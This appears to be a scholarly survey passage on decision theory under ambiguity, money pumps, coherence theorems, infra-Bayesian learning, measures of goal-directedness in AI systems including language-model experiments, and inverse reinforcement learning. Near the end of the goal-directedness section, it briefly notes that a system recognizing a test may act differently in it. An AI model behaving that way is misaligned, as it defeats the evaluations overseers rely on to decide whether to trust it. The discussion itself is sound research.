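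The urn agent's original set is not rectangular. An urn with 45 black balls gives yellow a probability of 1/6, and an urn with 15 gives black a probability of 1/3 after "not yellow", but no single urn gives both probabilities. The smallest rectangular set containing the original set includes this combination. Under it, "black or yellow" is worth 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/3 = 4/9. "Red or yellow" is still worth 1/2, so the agent prefers it both before and after the announcement. This removes the reversal, but the agent no longer makes the choice that Ellsberg's majority made.

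In the enlarged set, the probability of red also ranges from 1/5 to 5/9, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider therefore distinguish the probability laws that an agent considers possible from the priors that represent its preferences. The set of priors also reflects the agent's habit of reasoning backwards from later choices. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) describes the enlargement as adding experts to a panel until the set of their opinions is rectangular.

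An observer who offers only bets on the next announcement can't tell the original set from the enlarged one. In both, the probability of yellow ranges from 1/6 to 1/2 before the announcement, and the probability of red ranges from 2/5 to 2/3 after "not yellow". A bet on red, bought before the announcement and held to the end, distinguishes them. It is worth 1/3 with the original set and 1/5 with the enlarged one, so only the agent with the original set prefers it to a sure 1/4.

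Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent is first told whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, and a dynamically consistent agent can make Ellsberg's choices. An observer who assumes dynamic consistency may therefore need a different prior set for each order of announcements, even if the agent's knowledge of the urn never changes.

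Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency is problematic for the urn, but find it natural when people think about the future one step at a time. Their example is a quantity that rises or falls by 1 each period, where the chance of a rise always lies in the same interval around one half. Specifying that interval for each step produces a rectangular set.

### How to exploit a violation of independence

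One argument that a capable agent must satisfy independence is based on reversals. It starts by supposing that the urn agent holds the bet on "red or yellow".

1. The agent prefers "black or yellow" by enough to pay 0.02 for the exchange.
2. After "not yellow", it prefers red to black, whatever it would have received on yellow.
3. At each step it takes the option it prefers at that moment, without considering what it will do later.
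4. It therefore pays 0.02 for "black or yellow" and, after "not yellow", exchanges black for red. Whatever the colour, it ends up with the payoff of its original bet minus 0.02.
5. A capable agent would not accept a certain loss that it could have foreseen, so it would not have such preferences.

Reversing the preference in premise 2 doesn't help. If the agent preferred black after learning "not yellow", a trader could start by giving it a bet on black alone. The agent would pay to exchange this for a bet on red, which it prefers in advance, and would switch back once it learned "not yellow".

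The same method works against other violations of independence. Suppose an agent prefers f to g, but prefers a mixture of g and h to the same mixture of f and h. The agent pays to exchange the mixture containing f for the one containing g. If the mixture then yields g, the agent pays again to exchange g for f.

Such schemes are called *money pumps*. An agent can keep its Ellsberg preferences and still escape this one by giving up premise 2 or premise 3.

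### Planning ahead or sticking to the plan

An agent that plans ahead predicts that it will later switch from "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", so it refuses to pay 0.02 for "black or yellow". But the same foresight can lead it to pay to avoid information. Holding "black or yellow" without hearing the announcement is worth 2/3 to it. If it hears the announcement and can then switch, it will end up with "red or yellow", which is worth 1/2. It would therefore pay up to 1/6 not to hear the announcement.

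Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, find it absurd that an agent would pay to avoid information. They call a choice rational if the person who made it would not be embarrassed by an analysis of it, and they think a statistician who paid not to see data should be embarrassed. Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the agent is paying for commitment, not for ignorance, because the information would do it no harm if it could bind itself to a plan.

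Siniscalchi proposes a variant of the urn that separates the two. Without the announcement, the agent can bet only on "red or yellow", worth 1/2, or on black alone, worth 1/6. With the announcement, the agent can choose again after hearing it. If the agent can commit in advance, it can obtain "black or yellow", so the information is worth 1/6. If it can't commit, it will choose red after hearing "not yellow", and the information is worth nothing.

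The other response is *resolute choice*, which means carrying out the original plan even when the agent would choose differently if it compared the options afresh. The resolute agent bets on black after "not yellow" because that was part of the plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such an agent takes irrelevant past costs into account. In a version of their example, the agent can pay in advance to raise its payoff on yellow from 0 to 1, and chooses between red and black after "not yellow". At a price of 0.30 it pays and later bets on black, but at 0.35 it declines and later bets on red, even though the two situations after "not yellow" differ only in money already spent.

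Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed in 2007 that the agent should update only those priors that support its plan. In this example, it would discard every prior with fewer than 20 black balls if it had paid, and none if it had declined. An observer would therefore infer different sets of priors from its later bets in the two cases, although the agent had received the same information about the ball. Siniscalchi shares some of these misgivings, but sees no logical error in letting later preferences depend on the whole decision problem.

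No theory can fully offer all three of the properties Siniscalchi lists: unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, dynamic consistency, and *consequentialism*, under which choices depend only on what can still happen. Rectangular sets of priors restrict attitudes to ambiguity, planning ahead gives up dynamic consistency, and resolute choice gives up consequentialism. Knox's *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain* (2003) relaxes consequentialism for an investor who learns about unknown returns, and obtains a class of prior sets that includes all the rectangular ones and some others.

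Both sides agree that an agent that simply enters the money pump is making a mistake. Otherwise, they disagree about what a rational agent ought to do. Siniscalchi points out, however, that a preference between plans the agent can commit to and a later choice between actions are preferences over different objects. An observer must therefore find out how the agent plans before using both as evidence about the same set of priors. In particular, an agent's refusal to enter the money pump doesn't show that it maximizes expected utility.

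### Completeness and coherence theorems

There is a similar argument against incomplete preferences. Consider a Bewley agent whose probability of heads for the untested coin ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. It prefers a sure 0.5 to a sure 0.45, but can't rank a unit bet on heads against either. Suppose it may pick either option when it can't rank two, and ignores options it has already given up. Then it may trade the sure 0.5 for the bet and the bet for the sure 0.45, which leaves it worse off even if it knew both offers in advance. Unlike the urn agent, it could have refused either trade, because its preferences didn't require it to accept.

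*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes results about self-defeating choices as instances of a "large family of coherence theorems". Writers on AI safety have often used this idea to argue that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility, because otherwise they would pursue strategies worse than others available to them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem states this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't concern exploitation. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem shows that undominated policies maximize expected utility for some probability distribution, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

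Thornley also proposes that agents with incomplete preferences defend themselves by never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one they have already turned down. The Bewley agent may exchange the sure 0.5 for the bet, but must then refuse the sure 0.45. Thornley shows that this policy never requires the agent to act against a strict preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its later choices. He adds that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

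A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that the title is wrong and that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness itself. The objection to the title is partly about wording, since the cited theorems exist and some concern dominated choices. But Thornley is right that none of them derives all the axioms from the requirement to avoid such choices. His defence of incompleteness does not help the maxmin agent, whose preferences are complete, so that agent has to rely on planning ahead or on resolute choice.

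*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. It models such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. One member prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, and the other prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. The committee therefore prefers pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. Before any offers arrive, the members can agree to give up some vetoes at random, so that the committee sometimes trades mushroom for anchovy and sometimes trades anchovy for pepperoni. With suitable probabilities, it ends up with anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both members prefer.

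This argument assumes that the committee accepts only trades it strictly prefers, and that its members expect the same offers. The members must also think ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) uses a different rule, under which the agent picks a currently acceptable plan that was never strictly worse than another currently acceptable plan. Petersen proves that such an agent never ends up with a plan strictly worse than another available one, even if it replans at every step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do after it. That restriction isn't needed if the agent reasons backwards from the end. In the cases without chance events that Petersen analyses, the agent's preferences never become more complete unless unforeseen options appear,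 and even then some options remain unranked.

Petersen's proofs cover agents with definite probabilities and incomplete values, so they do not directly apply to the Bewley agent, which has definite values and a range of probabilities. But they do show that avoiding dominated choices does not in general require complete preferences.

These defences make choices harder for an observer to interpret, because the choices depend on history. The Bewley agent refuses to trade the bet for a sure 0.45 if it gave up a sure 0.5 to get the bet, but may accept the trade if it was given the bet at the start. Someone who saw only the refusal might wrongly conclude that the agent prefers the bet to 0.45.

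### Infra-Bayesian learners

In 2020 the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning agents based on maxmin. They wanted to avoid assuming, as the usual guarantees for Bayesian learners do, that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. A learner much smaller than its world can't describe that world completely, especially if the world contains other agents that reason about the learner. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial. For example, it might predict the weather on even-numbered days and allow any weather on the others.

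Each hypothesis is a set of measures, each with a constant attached, and the agent ranks plans by their lowest value over the set. A measure is like a probability distribution, except that its weights need not add up to 1. The value of a plan under a measure is the weighted sum of the plan's utilities plus the attached constant. If every measure's weights add up to 1, this is the variational formula, and the constants are the terms it adds to expected utility.

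The constants allow the agent to update without reversing its plan. In the urn example, let p be the proportion of black balls under one of the agent's priors. After "not yellow", the agent keeps the weights 1/3 for red and p for black without rescaling them, and adds the constant (2/3 − p) × g, where g is the utility it would have received on yellow. If yellow would have paid 1, a bet on red is now worth the lowest value of 1/3 + (2/3 − p) across its priors, which is 1/2. A bet on black is worth p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3. These are the values of "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" before the announcement, so the agent keeps to its plan.

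Finally, the agent shifts and rescales all the values so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1, which doesn't affect the ranking.

| Update after "not yellow" | Value of a bet on red | Value of a bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes's rule for every prior | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Infra-Bayesian, if yellow would have paid 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Infra-Bayesian, if yellow would have paid 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

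The agent keeps its Ellsberg choices and dynamic consistency but gives up consequentialism, so its choices can depend on unrealized outcomes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about past costs therefore applies to it too. Kosoy and Appel see this dependence as an advantage, because another agent's prediction of what the learner would do in one situation may affect what the learner receives in another.

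In each of the last two rows, the values of the two bets add up to 1. For payoffs between 0 and 1, an act that pays r on red and k on black is worth 0.4r + 0.6k in one row and (2/3)r + (1/3)k in the other. After the announcement, the agent therefore chooses exactly like an expected-utility maximizer whose probability of black is 60% or 33%, depending on a payoff that can no longer occur. An observer who saw only these later choices would find no sign of ambiguity.

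An observer who knows what yellow would have paid can find both ends of the agent's original range by running the experiment once with each payoff on yellow. A probability of 60% corresponds to 45 black balls among the 75 that aren't yellow, and 33% corresponds to 15 among 45.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

*Regret* is how far a learner's reward falls short of a benchmark. For an infra-Bayesian learner, the benchmark is the highest average reward v that it could have guaranteed if it had known from the start which of its hypotheses was true. A regret bound guarantees that the learner's expected total reward over T rounds is at least vT − R(T) in any environment consistent with that hypothesis. If R(T) grows more slowly than T, the guaranteed average reward approaches v. For example, with v = 0.4 and R(T) = 10√T, the guaranteed average is 0.3 after 10,000 rounds and 0.39 after a million.

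Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves bounds of this kind for an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, each with an unknown set of outcome distributions. In every round, an adversary may pick any distribution from the chosen option's set. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the approach to a much wider class of problems, including reinforcement learning with finitely many states. The upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, but they determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow as a power of T smaller than 1. The results don't address how much computation the learner needs. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) studies a predictor that may name several possible labels at once. For any class of hypotheses, the best achievable number of mistakes either stays bounded or grows in proportion to √T or T,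 up to logarithmic factors.

These theorems derive performance guarantees from a learner's hypotheses, and none of them recovers the hypotheses from its behaviour. The closest result is a duality theorem in Appel and Kosoy's *Basic Inframeasure Theory* (2020). It shows that the values an agent assigns to all possible payoff functions determine its set of measures, once the set includes every measure that could be added without changing any value. The smallest constant that can accompany a measure follows the same formula as the minimal cost c* of a variational agent. But the theorem takes the agent's numerical values as given, and an observer would first have to obtain them from choices.

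A good regret bound does not reveal what a learner believes. Suppose one learner comes to believe that a lever pays between 0.4 and 0.6 on average, and another that it pays between 0.4 and 0.9. If the only alternative is a sure 0.3, both will keep pulling the lever and meet the same benchmark of 0.4. To tell them apart, an observer would have to offer a bet against the lever, such as one that pays 1 minus the lever's payoff. This bet is worth 0.4 to the first learner and 0.1 to the second.

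## Whether satisfying the axioms shows that a system has goals

Before asking which objective an AI system has, an observer may want to know whether it has one at all. The representation theorems seem to offer an argument:

1. The system's choices satisfy the axioms.
2. Therefore some utility function and some beliefs represent those choices.
3. Therefore the system pursues what the utility function rewards.

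The first line is hard to establish, because a record covers only a few pairs of acts and a system never faces exactly the same choice twice. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly back. The customer may have wanted to spend time there. An observer who allows preferences over whole trips can explain away almost any apparent violation in this way.

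The theorems prove line 2 from line 1, but line 3 does not follow from line 2. Even if everyone agrees to represent choices by utility and probability, a utility function can also represent some behaviour that nobody would call pursuing a goal.

### A utility for every policy

A *policy* is a rule that gives a system's action after each history of observations. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, points out that any deterministic policy maximizes the following utility:

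U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over T steps, the system collects a total of T, the maximum possible, and each deviation from the policy would reduce that total by 1. Shah's example, a robot that only twitches, is a perfect expected-utility maximizer because each twitch is exactly the one that U rewards.

The construction needs a small change if the robot can run out of power. Until its battery ran low, a robot that pursued U would behave just like one that only twitches. It would then skip a twitch to recharge, giving up 1 unit of utility to gain more later, while the other robot would keep twitching until its battery died. To fit the robot that only twitches, the observer has to set the utility of every step after the first deviation from twitching to 0.

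All of this is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Their utility function is unique because it has to fit choices among lotteries, but a deterministic policy in a world without chance involves no lotteries. The axioms then require little more than a transitive ranking of histories, and the observer can always put the history that occurred at the top.

Shah argues against the claim that intelligence alone implies goal-directedness. He separately discusses the argument that people are likely to build goal-directed systems. Advanced AI systems could still have goals if he is right, but the evidence for those goals has to come from somewhere other than the axioms.

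### Limiting what the utility may reward

One reply restricts utility to outcomes. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers a world without chance in which utility depends only on the state at a fixed final time. Suppose a building has three rooms, with doors between every pair, and a robot always stays in the room where it starts. If this policy is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall, because a robot that starts in the kitchen could go to the hall but doesn't. By the same reasoning, the hall must be at least as good as the kitchen. This holds for every pair of rooms, so the policy is optimal only if all three are equally good, in which case every policy is optimal.

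The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state s at time t is the best final value reachable from it:

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1), over all states s′ reachable in one step.

Suppose that states A and B are both reachable from each of two earlier states, and the policy goes to A from one and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, A and B must have the same value, so the final states that the policy reaches from them must be equally good. If such equalities link all the final states, only a constant utility fits. Otherwise, the observer can sort the final states into groups of equal value, rank the groups by the policy's choices, and construct a utility that isn't constant.

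This restriction rules some policies out, but it misclassifies others. A robot instructed to stay at whatever post it starts from has a clear objective, yet it behaves like the robot in the three rooms and fails the test. Its objective depends on where it started, which the final state does not record. A robot that always moves left along a row of rooms passes, because its policy is optimal for a utility that favours the leftmost room. However, one line of code could produce the same movement. The theorem's proof also requires that the system know the current state, so the theorem cannot be used to test agents whose caution comes from uncertainty about the state.

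Another reply accepts any utility function but penalizes complicated ones. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that every object maximizes some utility function, but argues that a system will seem goal-directed if modelling it as a maximizer is a good idea. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned a similar idea into a calculation. They describe a *device* directly, by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimizes. They then use Bayes's rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device.

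Suppose a mouse makes ten left-or-right turns, so it can take any of 1,024 paths. If the mouse is a device that turns at random, each path has a probability of 1/1,024. If it is an agent, it is equally likely to be heading for any of eight places, each reached by only one path, so each of those eight paths has a probability of 1/8, which is 128 times higher. An observer who began with even odds and sees the mouse take one of those eight paths should be 99% sure that it is an agent.

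The observer could add Shah's utilities to the list of possible goals, one for each path. If the agent hypothesis consisted only of these 1,024 utilities, with equal weights, it would also give every path a probability of 1/1,024. The mouse's path would then be no evidence for or against that hypothesis. So the observer can allow Shah's utilities without gaining any evidence that the twitching robot has goals, because describing the right utility takes as much information as listing the twitches.

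The answer still depends on which devices and goals the observer considers simple. Ten left turns could come from a mouse that wants the cheese at the end of that path or from a device that always turns left. The observer also has to make an assumption about the mouse's beliefs. If the mouse expects the cheese to be where it was yesterday, its path may look random to an observer who assumes it knows where the cheese is today.

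Grace accepts Shah's construction but thinks that looking coherent from outside isn't enough. In one example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership at 5 dollars a week, then upgrades to 7 dollars for added morning classes. It then takes a 1 dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings, and ends up paying 6 dollars for a membership that excludes the classes. Some utility function rewards exactly this sequence. But if the program internally prefers saving money and having a better membership, and weighs the two inconsistently, then the program or its makers have a reason to correct it. Grace expects such corrections to produce a less wasteful version of the program, and only rarely one that values an exact sequence of actions.

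She adds that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that it may not apply to a system without anything like preferences. Her argument therefore helps predict how a system with preferences will change, but it can't show that a particular system has preferences.

### Changing the world and watching the response

The observer can tell the cheese-seeking mouse from the device that always turns left by moving the cheese. *Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a causal definition. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself doesn't qualify. The twitching robot doesn't either. A maxmin agent can qualify, because the definition doesn't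 require expected utility.

The system has to learn about the change before it can adapt, whether by observing it, being told about it or being retrained. An agent that still believes its actions have their old effects will behave like a device. The definition also gives only a yes-or-no answer and doesn't measure how strongly a system pursues a goal.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure with degrees. As Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, quote its definition, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility to the extent that the hypothesis that it optimizes that utility predicts it well. The hypothesis must allow for imperfect optimizers. For each level of expected utility that the system could attain, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that reaches this level with the most randomness,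 or *entropy*. *Maximum-entropy goal-directedness* is the predictive success of the best of these policies, compared with guessing:

MEG(π) = max over q of E_π[ Σₜ ( log q(aₜ | xₜ) − log(1/nₜ) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, q ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for the chosen utility, and E_π averages over what happens when the system follows π. At step t, the system observes xₜ and picks aₜ from nₜ possible actions. For a single decision, q is the exponential model of noisy choice applied to expected utility, except that β may be negative.

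With base-2 logarithms, a mouse that chooses between two paths and always takes the one with the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum. It scores 0.53 if it takes that path 90% of the time and 0 if it chooses at random. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1, with a negative β. If the system can't affect the utility, every q is uniform and the score is 0 whatever the system does.

When the goal is unknown, the observer takes the highest score over a class of utilities, such as all those that depend on certain variables. The choice of class is crucial because Shah's construction gives every deterministic policy the maximum score if the utility may depend on the whole history and the action.

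The measure takes its probabilities from the observer's model of the world. So a mouse that always takes the wrong path in search of cheese because someone has misled it gets the same score, with the same negative β, as a mouse that dislikes cheese.

### Objectives that expected utility misses

A test built on expected utility can also fail to detect goals in an agent that is merely cautious. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payoff and a bet on the untested coin that pays 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise, all in units of utility. The sure payoff is 0.45 or 0.35, and the bet is on A or not-A, with all four combinations equally common. The maxmin agent with P(A) from 0.4 to 0.6 values either bet at 0.4. Its choices are completely predictable, and it always aims for a high payoff. The scores below use maximum-entropy goal-directedness with P(A) = 0.5.

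| Agent | When the sure amount is 0.45 | When the sure amount is 0.35 | Score per choice, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with P(A) = 0.5 | Bets | Bets | 1 |
| Maxmin with P(A) from 0.4 to 0.6 | Takes the sure amount | Bets | 0.15 |
| Random | Either | Either | 0 |

The maxmin agent scores only slightly better than the random one, and no other single probability gives it a higher score. The best-fitting β is about 9, which makes the agent look like a careless optimizer. If the observer replaces expected utility in the formula for q with the lowest expected utility over the agent's set of priors, the score rises to 1.

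To get this improvement, the observer has to specify the prior set. If the observer considers 16 possible widths for the interval around 0.5, naming one takes 4 bits. The maxmin hypothesis saves about 0.85 bits per choice, so after five choices it has saved more than those 4 bits. For a variational agent, the observer has to specify a penalty for every prior, which may take much more information, although a multiplier agent adds only the number θ.

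Without such a penalty, admitting maxmin agents would make the test far too easy to pass, because maxmin can fit any set of answers to some questionnaires with three states. The set of priors that explains those answers has one prior for each refusal, so it takes about as long to describe as a list of the refusals. The maxmin hypothesis is therefore no more compact than the list, just as Shah's utility is no more compact than a list of twitches.

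### Whether language models use their abilities

A system can also score badly because it lacks the ability to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticize earlier measures, including the maximum-entropy one that Everitt helped to develop, for often equating goal-directedness with task performance. They ask how far a model uses the abilities it has:

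GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

For example, suppose towers of two blocks stacked at random average 15 cm, and a model measures blocks well enough that it could build towers averaging 17 cm. If its towers actually average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

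The experiments used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. There were four main tasks:

- build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them;
- divide blocks of known height between two towers of nearly equal height, on paper;
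- plan such towers and then build them, with a 20% chance that an action is replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia;
- do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Everitt and colleagues also tested each skill separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block. They used the errors in these subtasks to simulate how well a model would do if it applied the same skills to the whole task. In March and April 2025, eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks.

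Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they got lower goal-directedness scores.

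The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, their order was also similar when ranked by how persistently they rebuilt a fallen tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Longer conversations did not explain most of the shortfall. The Gemini models generally did better when they did the subtasks one after another in a single conversation than when they did the whole task.

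This measure handles beliefs better than the maximum-entropy measure. If a model misjudges a height equally badly in the subtask and in the main task, the error counts as a limit on its ability. But the method assumes that a model performs closer to its full ability on a short subtask than on a long task, so a model that falls equally short in both gets a perfect score.

A low score also applies only to the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing either objective very effectively.

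### Comparing a model's moves with its own map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to measure beliefs directly. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to walk to a goal square, one step at a time. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from open rooms to mazes. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers generated 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each.

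The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. But when the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only those runs might think the model also had the goal of collecting keys.

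The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small neural network that predicts what is in each square of the grid from the language model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two steps on average. The researchers could then check whether each move was optimal on the real grid and whether it was optimal on the map decoded by the probe.

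| Wall density | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Share of mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 58% of the mistakes were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some of the agreement must be due to chance. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually lead towards the goal, so many mistakes would be optimal even on an unrelated map. The last column is highest in the open grids, where chance matters most.

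The decoded map also accounts for the model's moves less well overall than the real grid does (82.5% versus 86.9%, averaged over grid sizes). Allowing several candidate positions for the model and the goal reverses this, but a larger set of candidates makes any move easier to justify, so a set of maps needs the same penalty as a set of priors.

The researchers also used a probe to look for plans. From activity just after the model had finished reasoning, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing. From activity before the reasoning began, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7% of cases, against about 0.1% for guessing. So the activity contains information about the route as well as the next step. It is less clear that the model uses this information in the form the probes read. When the researchers replaced parts of the model's activity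 with activity from a different grid, its moves changed only if the replacement was made in all layers at once.

### Goals in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, relief from hunger or keeping the cheese from another mouse. An observer can always add a condition to a goal to get another goal that also fits the mouse's behaviour. A score therefore describes how well a formal model fits the mouse's behaviour, and a different model would give a different score.

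Another objection is that the models become unmanageable when agents respond to one another. If two mice race for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

They argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, which shows that raw weights can be hard to read. Arghal and colleagues instead read a model's activity and recovered the goal's approximate position from it. But that position was in the prompt, so their result shows that a model can represent a goal it was given, not that an observer could discover a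 goal nobody had specified.

The best answer to the argument about cheese is that different goals lead to different behaviour in some situations. The observer can swap the cheese for another kind, feed the mouse first or remove its rival. Each test rules out some goals, much as each choice between a bet and a lottery narrowed the range for the trader's probability of rain. If several goals remain, the observer can report all of them. Once the observer has fixed the class of utilities, the environment and the assumptions about beliefs, the score is a fact about the system that anyone can check. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet people measure it objectively. The difficulty with two mice limits what observers can compute, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure.

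Rajcic and Søgaard come close to this position themselves. They accept that the measures can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings, and they recommend watching systems in realistic simulations. Some tests already vary the situation this way. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a scale that rates a system's purpose from 0, for purely reactive behaviour, to 4, for policies that persist across contexts. Assessors try to distract or redirect the system and check whether it keeps pursuing its goal.

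The answer applies only to situations the observer can create. Two goals that lead to the same actions in every test may lead to different actions after deployment, and a system that recognizes a test may act differently in it. Those untested situations can matter most to someone deciding whether to trust an AI system.

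## Inferring rewards and beliefs from a policy

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a *reward function*, which gives a number for each step, and an algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines *inverse reinforcement learning* as the problem of finding a reward function that explains a given policy, or recorded examples of one. Engineers use it to teach robots tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to describe. Any reward function that reproduces the behaviour may be enough for that, but an observer who wants to know a system's objective needs the correct one.

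In the usual setting, an agent observes its state s, takes action a, and moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). It receives the reward R(s, a, s′) and tries to maximize its expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Most methods assume that the observer knows T and γ.

### What an optimal policy leaves open

If every step brings the same reward, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward explains any behaviour at all. Even if the observer excludes that answer, adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the best policies unchanged. So does *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999:

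R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ can be any function of the situation. The term γΦ(s′) at one step cancels the term −Φ(s) at the next, which the agent discounts by γ. Over a whole path only −Φ(starting situation) remains, and no policy can change that.

Suppose a mouse can be in a hall or a kitchen, the floor at the kitchen door is wet, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The first reward function below gives 1 for each step that begins in the kitchen and −3 for crossing the wet floor to get in. The second applies potential shaping to the first, with a potential Φ of 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall.

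| Step | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | −3 | 6 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen to hall | 1 | −9 |

One mouse enjoys being in the kitchen and the other only enjoys going in, yet both rank all policies identically when the discount factor γ is 0.9. For a mouse in the hall, entering and staying is worth −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6 under the first reward and 6 under the second. If γ falls to 0.5, entering and staying is worth −3 + 0.5 × 2 = −2 to the first mouse, which therefore stays in the hall, but it is still worth 6 to the second.

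A perfectly optimal mouse reveals even less. It would behave the same way if the penalty for crossing the floor were anything below 9, so its policy doesn't show how it would rank two suboptimal policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that optimal behavior leaves such rankings undetermined in every environment except those with a single situation and two actions.

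Noise helps identify the reward, as it did with single choices. Under the exponential noise model with β known, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by a change that leaves each action's expected reward the same, or by both. Neither change affects the ranking of policies, so an observer with the right noise model can recover the whole ranking for that environment.

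### Watching the agent in a second environment

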